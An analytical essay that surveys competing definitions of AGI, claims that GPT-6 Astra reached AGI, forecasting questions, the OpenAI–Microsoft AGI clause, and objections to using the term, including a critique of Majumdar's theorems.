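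The chess example is the weakest of the four arguments. The two masters are equally good at chess, but the one who needed a year would probably learn a second game sooner. If general intelligence includes the ability to learn new tasks, she has more of it. Story's objection is difficult for Chen and his co-authors because it uses their own definition, although the word "almost" may let them exclude motor control.

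*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because many people use "AGI" for a particular threshold, such as the ability to do most paid work. Someone could grant that LLMs have a fair amount of general intelligence and still deny that AGI has arrived. Conner notices a similar slip from "intelligence" to "general intelligence". People would surely call an alien intelligent if it answered questions by radio, but it is less obvious that they would call it *generally* intelligent.

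So far the disagreement is mostly about meaning. A reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, combines the two kinds of disagreement. They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, and that this meaning was broadly stable for years until people recently weakened it by equating AGI with benchmark scores or economically useful work. This history is too simple, because Gubrud's use of the term in 1997 already concerned systems that could replace people in industrial and military operations, and OpenAI's economic definition dates from 2018.

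Their more interesting argument cites an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same final ratings. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was noted in the input. Recognising that one doesn't know enough is a cognitive task that people can typically do, at least some of the time. The result therefore counts against Chen and his co-authors on their own definition, without appealing to what AGI used to mean. However, the study dates from 2025 and would need to be repeated with current models.

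Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from its labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is much weaker evidence because it is a forecast and because productivity depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do.

### Claims and denials after GPT-6 Astra

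Business leaders had been announcing AGI for months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and they meant different things by the term. Fortune (2026) explains that Huang said "we've achieved AGI" in March just after the podcaster Lex Fridman had proposed a test of whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep that value. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His claim is much less surprising once one knows the test, though an example of such a company would strengthen it.

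The investor Marc Andreessen told a podcaster that several models had crossed the line to AGI in the first half of 2026. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports his reason, that 99% of the time their answers were better than those he would get from almost any expert he could ask. That is a high standard, but it applies only to answering questions. An AI could meet it and still be unable to finish a week's work without help.

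Brockman's claim at Astra's release is a harder case because he gave no definition. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Earlier in the year, though, he had told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he expected AGI to still have an uneven profile, but with a "floor" high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

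If Brockman still meant this in September, his claim can be checked. AGI Society lists scores that OpenAI itself reported for Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores do not seem to show a floor of competence across almost all computer tasks. But benchmark builders tend to choose tasks that are hard for current models, so an ordinary office worker might see far fewer failures. A fair test would sample the tasks people actually do at their computers.

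ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition requires both breadth and efficiency. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the benchmark's levels, so it was more efficient than people by this measure. But success in games with fixed rules cannot establish that a system can acquire *any* skill, and ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop, who wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

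Knoop's "yet" matters because more evidence of the right kind could presumably change his mind. He isn't objecting to anyone's use of a word. The computer scientist Toby Walsh is more pessimistic about tests. He told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a very specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for it, because of the word "general".

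When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports. Yet Marcus seems to agree with OpenAI about much of what Astra did. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction, in which he called the model "pretty impressive" and accepted that it was probably a genuine advance. Marcus also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needed explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had built some while solving problems. His disagreement with Huang is therefore mainly about the standard a system has to meet to count as AGI.

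People also disagree about which system the evidence applies to. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Provided it survives scrutiny, the proof is evidence that OpenAI has AGI if AGI can be a collection of systems, but it is little evidence about Astra if AGI has to be one system.

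### One claim under six positions

In June 2026, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, tried to make such disagreements easier to judge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* presents a framework called DAF-AGI, which groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement. It adds a sixth position that rejects any fixed threshold.

Aguilera Briones rates a representative of each family as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether the definition can be tested, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies a standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. There is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it from outside, and who may revise it.

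The framework was then applied to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Position | What counts | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks better than people | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing paid work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
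| Levels of capability | Place on a scale such as Morris and colleagues' | No, because the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | A full profile of human mental abilities | No, because the profile had large gaps |
| Skill acquisition | Learning new tasks efficiently | No, because of low scores on new puzzles |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects a shared threshold | Refuses to answer |

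Only a performance-based definition could confirm the claim. Aguilera Briones traces the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult", which sounds like the standard of Hendrycks and co-authors. They require a system to match such an adult across the whole range of abilities, whereas the claim mentions only "many" tasks. A person who hears the claim may therefore think a system has passed a much harder test than it has.

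This is a good diagnosis, but the finding is less impressive than it sounds. Aguilera Briones wrote both the claim, drawing on arguments circulating at the time, and the performance-based definition, whereas the other four families are represented by published definitions. The claim and the performance-based definition are both about outperforming people on tasks, so they were always likely to fit. To check whether the result depended on the grouping, Aguilera Briones regrouped the definitions into those based on output and those based on underlying capacity, and found the same split, but this regrouping keeps the distinction that produced the result.

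A single author chose the definitions, did all the scoring and ran the demonstration. The paper acknowledges this and calls its result a plausibility argument rather than a validation. Other people would have to score the same definitions, and some new ones, to show whether the ratings are more than one reader's judgement.

The verdicts have also become dated. The "no" for skill acquisition was based on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which scored 24% on the second version of the ARC puzzles. Astra has since beaten the human baseline for efficiency on the third version, which makes the "no" harder to defend under the same definition. The paper is right that more evidence cannot settle which definition to choose. But if systems improve until they satisfy every definition, people will be able to agree that AGI has arrived even if they still disagree about what the term means.

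Until then, the facts in dispute depend on the definition. For Chen and his co-authors, the question is whether LLMs can do less glamorous cognitive tasks, such as noticing that the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. For ARC Prize, it is whether Astra's efficiency extends beyond games with fixed rules. For Marcus, it is how many of his and Brundage's ten tasks a system can complete, which somebody could test by giving it the tasks.

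### Forecasts with different finishing lines

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two well-known questions about AGI. In a July 2026 copy of its question list, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" one. Each question requires a single system to meet all of its criteria.

| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
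| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on questions about what an ambiguous word refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a large exam, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, after training on fewer than ten such exams | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, on the first attempt |
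| Other | Explore every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a robot body |

The robot may not account for the whole four-year difference. The model car is the most obvious difference between the questions, but the second also requires a much harder conversation, and the other criteria differ too. Suppose machines will pass the two-hour conversation in 2031 and assemble the car in 2032, and can already do the rest. Removing the car would then bring the date forward by only one year, because machines would still not pass the conversation until 2031. To find out how much the robot adds, Metaculus would need a third question, identical to the second but without the car.

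The "weak" question is also stricter than the other in at least one respect. A system trained on hundreds of SAT papers could meet every criterion in the right-hand column but fail the mathematics criterion in the left. Much of the left-hand column looks easy for 2026 models, so the "weak" question may remain open partly because nobody has shown one system meeting all its criteria under the stated conditions.

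The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a more demanding definition, which requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and so would not think AGI more likely than not by that year.

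This definition does not require a robot, yet its date is 18 years later than the one for Metaculus's "general" AI, which does require one. Embodiment therefore cannot explain the gap. The standard of comparison probably explains some of it, since beating nine-tenths of professionals in every desk job is much harder than passing an exam and a long conversation. But the two groups of forecasters may also have different views about progress, and the published medians cannot separate the two explanations. Because the panel has to agree that AGI exists, a forecaster must also predict how people will use the word, as well as what machines will do.

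Differences in definition may not explain every gap between forecasts. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. It gave the same chance of "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, only by 2116.

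In a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked, Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task, they could do every occupation. Read literally, the second milestone should come no later than the first, but the survey's estimates put it 69 years later.

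The respondents were probably not applying the definitions as written. "Every task" may bring to mind a list of familiar tasks, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, plumbers and primary school teachers. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about the same definition can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. In the survey a year earlier, the date for full automation was 2164, so it moved by 48 years even though the question stayed the same. A journal published the 2023 results only in October 2025, so they look more recent than they are.

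The dimensions help to check whether two forecasts concern the same event, but they cannot explain a gap between forecasts that comes from how a question is phrased. Even if everyone adopted the Institute's definition, forecasters would still disagree about whether recent progress will continue, and about how long it takes to get from doing most of a professional's work to doing all of it reliably. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

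### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI had commercial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, except AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recounts that OpenAI would determine when it had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration, which would have let it keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one.

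The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter would have given a court little guidance. Later news reports, which Kahn repeats, described a contract that defined AGI much more specifically, as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. The figure reportedly came from the maximum return owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. This definition is a very poor account of intelligence, but it makes sense as a contract term because it would have kept Microsoft's access in place until its investment had paid off.

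The profit threshold can't be placed on most of the six dimensions. It specifies nothing about learning, embodiment or autonomy, and its scope is whatever customers will pay for. The dimensions still explain why the charter and the contract could lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A system that could do most paid work would satisfy the charter, but if fierce competition kept its price close to its cost, it might never earn $100 billion.

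In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI. Its rights to use OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and now include models developed after AGI. The panel reduced the conflict of interest, but the announcement did not specify which definition of AGI the panel would apply. Experts who agreed about every fact could still have disagreed about whether a system was AGI if one judged it by the jobs it could do and another by its memory.

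The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. It is unclear from the published terms why the companies made the change, or whether the panel still has anything to do. They may have wanted predictable payments, so the change is not proof that they had found AGI impossible to define.

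OpenAI's president, Brockman, said in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here. This was a personal opinion, and little money seems to have depended on it under the published terms. Two years earlier, the same remark might have raised legal concerns at Microsoft.

Even the $100 billion profit definition would have left facts to dispute. A system "capable of" generating such profits need not have generated them yet, so someone would have had to predict its sales, its costs and competitors' prices. The companies would also have had to agree on how many years of profit to count and how much of it came from the system rather than from OpenAI's brand and sales staff.

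## Objections to defining AGI at all

Some people conclude from these disputes that nobody should try to define AGI. They argue that the term misleads people, that AGI is a poor research goal, that every definition favours somebody's values, or that the concept breaks down mathematically. Someone could accept any one of these objections and reject the others.

### A word with too many meanings

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that it was time to stop using the term "AGI". She imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One uses "AGI" for OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third for an AI that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious. If all three said that AGI would be dangerous, they would be agreeing on very little, because each would mean a different kind of system.

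Toner accepts that vague words such as "love" and "justice" can be useful. She compares AGI to a cloud, which people can point to from a distance but not from inside. In the early 2000s, when a typical AI system could filter spam or read postcodes but not both, "AGI" referred clearly enough to something much broader. Today's best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She thinks the differences between definitions would have mattered less if machines had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a human, because they would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

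One reply is that the term still refers to something. In the forum discussion *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore*, a participant says that AGI centrally means "the type of AI that changes everything", and that nobody can restate a full definition in every comment. This is a good argument for using the term as shorthand among people who share assumptions, but a poor one for using it in announcements to the public.

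Another participant argues that the term helps with prediction. If general intelligence is a distinct kind of thing, and anything that has it could automate the economy, then recognising it in a system would let us predict what the system could do, much as a doctor who recognises measles can predict the course of the illness. But the argument works only if general intelligence is as distinct as measles, and it is circular if "AGI" just means AI that changes everything.

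A better reply is that people can remove most of the ambiguity by stating their position on each dimension. Toner describes each meaning in only a phrase, so some entries below are inferences.

| Dimension | o3 with tools | Self-sufficient machine civilisation | Conscious copy of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Many tasks on a computer | Everything civilisation needs | Whatever a human mind can do |
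| Standard of comparison | Not specified | Good enough to manage without people | A human |
| Acquiring knowledge and skills | Not specified | Not specified | As a brain does |
| Embodiment | Not required | Machines for physical work | Not specified |
| Human-like or alien cognition | Either | Either | Human-like, and conscious |
| Autonomy | Not required | Complete | Not specified |

Toner could answer that anyone who has filled in a column no longer needs the word "AGI". But a paper or forecast can define the word once and then use it throughout, as a contract does with its terms. Getting people to stick to the definition is harder. In the forum post *AGI considered harmful*, Milan complains that everyone now says AGI is poorly specified and then discusses when it will arrive.

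The six dimensions also leave the word "can" somewhat ambiguous, so people who agree on all six could still disagree about what a model "can" do. A commenter on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a forum response to Toner, asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. One could also say the Stone Age, because people already had the brains and lacked only the surroundings, or never, because no single person in a room with a notepad could do it.

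### AGI as a goal for research

A vague term may do more harm when a whole field adopts it as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" and argue that talk of AGI makes them worse.

- Illusion of consensus. People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Bad science. Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
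- Presumed neutrality. Researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones.
- Goal lottery. Money, fashion or luck decides which goals the field adopts.
- Generality debt. Developers rely on a tool's being "general" to put off deciding what it is for.
- Exclusion. Experts from other fields, and the people a technology affects, have no say in its goals.

The illusion of consensus could do damage if, for example, a foundation paid two teams to "build AGI" when one wanted a robot that learns as a child does and the other wanted an LLM that does office work. The teams might not discover that they disagree until one announces success and the other denies it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to treat such disagreement, which they don't consider bad in itself, as a sign of conflicting values and to discuss it openly. They recommend replacing the single goal with many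 specific ones and spreading computing power more evenly among them.

They also consider the reply that better definitions could avoid the traps while keeping AGI as the goal. They concede that Morris and colleagues arguably avoid the illusion of consensus, and that others may avoid the remaining traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal mostly for the sake of a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the terms "intelligence" and "generality" attract hype however carefully researchers define them.

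A loose shared goal can still be useful. "Curing cancer" covers hundreds of diseases, yet it has helped raise money and bring together researchers who then chose narrower targets. Goertzel's AGI conferences similarly gave people with incompatible methods a reason to meet. The comparison with cancer is imperfect, because doctors mostly agree on whether a patient still has the disease. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves accept that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial in some cases, such as climate change.

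Neither side has much direct evidence. The six traps also exist where nobody mentions AGI, as the paper's example of researchers chasing benchmark scores shows. To test whether pursuing AGI makes the traps worse, someone could check whether papers that name AGI as their aim make vaguer claims than similar papers that don't.

The argument is more convincing against AGI as *the* goal of the field than against AGI as one goal among many. If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is an odd fallback, since it could easily create its own illusion of consensus. OpenAI already says that it wants AGI to benefit all of humanity. The researchers would answer that democratic procedures should settle what counts as a benefit.

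The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a more basic objection, comparing general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. She argues that scientists now divide intelligence into many capabilities, so researchers should study those. The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (4gravitons, 2025) largely accepts this about science but replies that AGI can still make sense as a product. A word processor covers enough of a bundle of tasks that offices stopped paying people to do them by hand, and it does so without depending on any single property of word processing. AGI would cover a broader bundle.

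This is a good answer to Vallor, since a set of tasks can be worth naming even if nothing unites them. But the post conflates two thresholds, changing workplaces radically and making human intelligence uneconomic. Word processors radically changed secretarial work without coming close to making human intelligence uneconomic.

### Intelligence as a thick concept

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a "thick" concept because intelligence is one. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling a man cruel, for example, indicates roughly what he does and also condemns it. Anyone who defines AGI must choose which abilities count and what counts as using them well. Suppose a system writes a flawless legal brief, then bluntly tells a grieving widow that her husband's death was avoidable. Whether its reply to the widow shows a lack of intelligence depends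 partly on whether one counts tact as intelligence.

Although intelligence is a thick concept, some claims about it are factual. Health is also a thick concept, but whether a patient's blood pressure has fallen is a fact. Similarly, a system's score is a fact once people have chosen the tests and how to weight them.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts, including art and democracy, "essentially contested", meaning that people dispute them endlessly and for good reasons. Such a concept stands for a valued achievement with several parts, which people can weigh differently and revise as circumstances change. Each side knows that others use the concept differently. Gallie also required the sides to trace the concept back to a shared model, so that they are arguing about the same thing and not using one word for two different things.

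AGI meets most of the conditions for an essentially contested concept, but it is doubtful that its competing definitions start from a shared model. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and Legg's definition starts from it, but Legg and Hutter's formula does not. Toner's three speakers may instead be using one word for different things, like people who confuse a river bank with a savings bank. If so, they would do best to use different words, whereas people who dispute an essentially contested concept can learn from the argument. Some researchers see the dispute over what privacy means as useful in this way, because it helps the concept adapt to new technology.

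### Whose purposes a framework serves

Even a framework that offers only a common language may not be neutral. Morris and colleagues want their levels to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress. *Unsocial Intelligence* objects that these purposes may need different standards. A framework for assessing risk might give most weight to hacking and virology, though somebody would still have to decide which risks matter most. A framework for measuring progress might give more weight to reading and mathematics.

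Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation, which illustrate the problem. Critics cited in *Unsocial Intelligence* argue that the driving levels, supposedly just a way to simplify communication, present automated cars as the future of transport. The levels don't cover other goals a city might have, such as reducing the number of cars.

Choosing what to measure serves some purposes better than others, so even a neutral-looking framework favors some people's purposes. But that choice doesn't bias the measurement itself, and people with opposed purposes can use the same result. For example, a trade union could use a company's own tests to predict which union members will lose their jobs.

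### How companies use visions of AGI

The objection is more serious when the people who choose the definition also profit from it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions mostly serve either the finances of those trying to build AGI or the mystique of fringe ideologies. The reported $100 billion clause in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft fits this argument well, but the definitions by Chollet and Marcus fit it badly because they make it harder for companies to claim success.

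In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett finds that each author denies being a prophet while making prophecies, presents AGI as the next step in history, admits risks within an optimistic story, and implies that his company is indispensable without presenting it as a business. Barkett argues that such essays help give the companies authority over the future and leave out alternatives such as slower development or different people in charge.

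Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that reading them closely cannot show whether they persuaded anyone. The similarities might also come from the genre, and reading essays by executives in other industries could test this. Dropping the word "AGI" would probably not help much, because Amodei dislikes it and already writes "powerful AI" instead.

Vagueness may also help companies raise money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them now. When a technology is vaguely defined, it is harder to show that it has failed, and it can keep attracting investors who each imagine something different. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much investment depends on vagueness. Its account also applies less well to executives who say that AGI has already arrived,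 because people can check that claim once the speaker defines the term.

The natural reply to this objection is that people can state their values openly and argue about them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree, since they regard value-laden choices as matters of legitimate disagreement, not flaws. DAF-AGI's audit of who wrote a definition and who benefits from it is one way to do this. Openness has limits, though, because a company that candidly explained its definition would still have far more money and publicity than its critics.

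### Theorems about AGI

Majumdar objects on mathematical grounds that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what time, memory and other resources the system may use. Once these are specified, he counts a system as AGI if it satisfies nine conditions, including breadth, learning, robustness and autonomy.

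His first theorem is that the verdict depends on the mix of tasks, much as scores on Legg and Hutter's measure depend on how the environments are weighted. The theorem assumes little beyond performance that varies across tasks.

The next theorem concerns small changes in the mix of tasks. Let δ be the share of failures that the breadth condition tolerates, say 5%. If the system fails even one possible task, someone could make that task 6% of the mix, and the system would no longer qualify. Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can destroy AGI, but his theorem covers only changes larger than δ. A system with some margin can still qualify after smaller changes. If it fails 1% of the mix, shifting 4% of the weight to other tasks can raise its failures to 5% at most.

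His theorem on robustness has a similar gap. It is supposed to show that a guarantee fails if some disturbance, such as rewording the tasks, makes the system do worse on any share of them. But the proof works only if the guarantee allows no exceptions. A guarantee that allows exceptions on 5% of tasks still holds if rewording harms performance on 1%.

Majumdar also borrows a standard result about learning from practice tasks:

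average gap between practice and new tasks ≤ √(2I/n).

In this inequality, scores run from 0 to 1, n is the number of practice tasks, and I measures how much the trained system depends on which tasks it practised. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the two scores differ by at most 0.1. Majumdar infers that a small I makes good practice results poor evidence of broad ability. The inequality suggests the opposite, because a smaller I lowers the maximum gap between the two scores.

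He claims that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can always determine from another program's code whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a program first runs an arbitrary calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, behaves like a known AGI. Classifying this program requires determining whether the calculation finishes, and Turing's work implies that no program can do this for every calculation.

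But Majumdar considers only systems that stay within a fixed budget, including a time limit. A tester could run this program until the deadline and fail it if it was still calculating. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, so it doesn't apply as directly as his proof assumes. A similar result might hold for infinite families of tasks, but it would need a different proof.

Even if the theorem held, it would rule out only a certifier that is right about every possible system. A certifier could still be right about many systems and decline to judge the rest. Majumdar also concludes that a system cannot improve itself by a method that relies on certifying its successors as AGI. That may be so, but the system could instead check whether each successor does better on a set of tests.

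Practical tests remain useful despite these objections. If a system fails at least 5% of a stated mix of tasks, it has at most a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of passing 100 tasks drawn at random from that mix. Passing all 100 is therefore good evidence of how a system performs on that mix, though not on every other mix. Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors, but this applies only to predictions that leave the tasks unspecified. The theorems do not undermine a forecast of when a system will pass a list of tests.

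### Replacing the term

Toner thinks people use "AGI" mainly to predict a sudden change in how the world works, or to say that AI still has a long way to go. She recommends that people predicting a sudden change name the milestone that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research. For people who mean that AI has a long way to go, she suggests "superintelligence", which she thinks is still distant enough to serve that purpose. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* adds that specific terms make it easier to prove a theory wrong.

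Others have proposed different replacements. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a forum post, lists several and notes weaknesses in some. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt, prefers "Obsoleting Machine", meaning a machine that produces labour. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* reports that Huang has called AGI milestones "kind of senseless at this point" and would rather ask whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens".

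| Replacement | What it means | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI does all the work of AI researchers | Breadth, since such a system might be poor at other work |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | Everything that happens earlier, such as mass unemployment |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Early warning, since the most important changes may come first |
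| Point of no return | The day people lose the ability to reduce the risk from AI significantly | A clear threshold, since they may lose it gradually |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes society enormously | Any account of which abilities would do it |
| Obsoleting Machine | A machine that produces labour | Thinking that nobody pays for |
| Superintelligence | AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways | The human level, which many people want to discuss |
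| Profitable AI | AI that earns more than it costs | Whether the work is good for anyone else |

TechRadar objects to defining AGI by profit because scams are profitable too. The term "superintelligence" may soon become unclear too. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* already criticizes executives for misusing it.

If a term refers to a capability, researchers can test for it before anyone deploys the system, but they can't tell from the result what will happen to jobs or safety. Terms for effects describe what people care about, but the effects depend on deployment as well as capability. Even a specific term needs a threshold. Obsolete points out that automating 99.9% of a process can be very different from automating all of it, because someone still has to be there to do the rest.

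Toner also recommends describing vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Everyone would notice such growth, but it would come much too late to serve as a warning.
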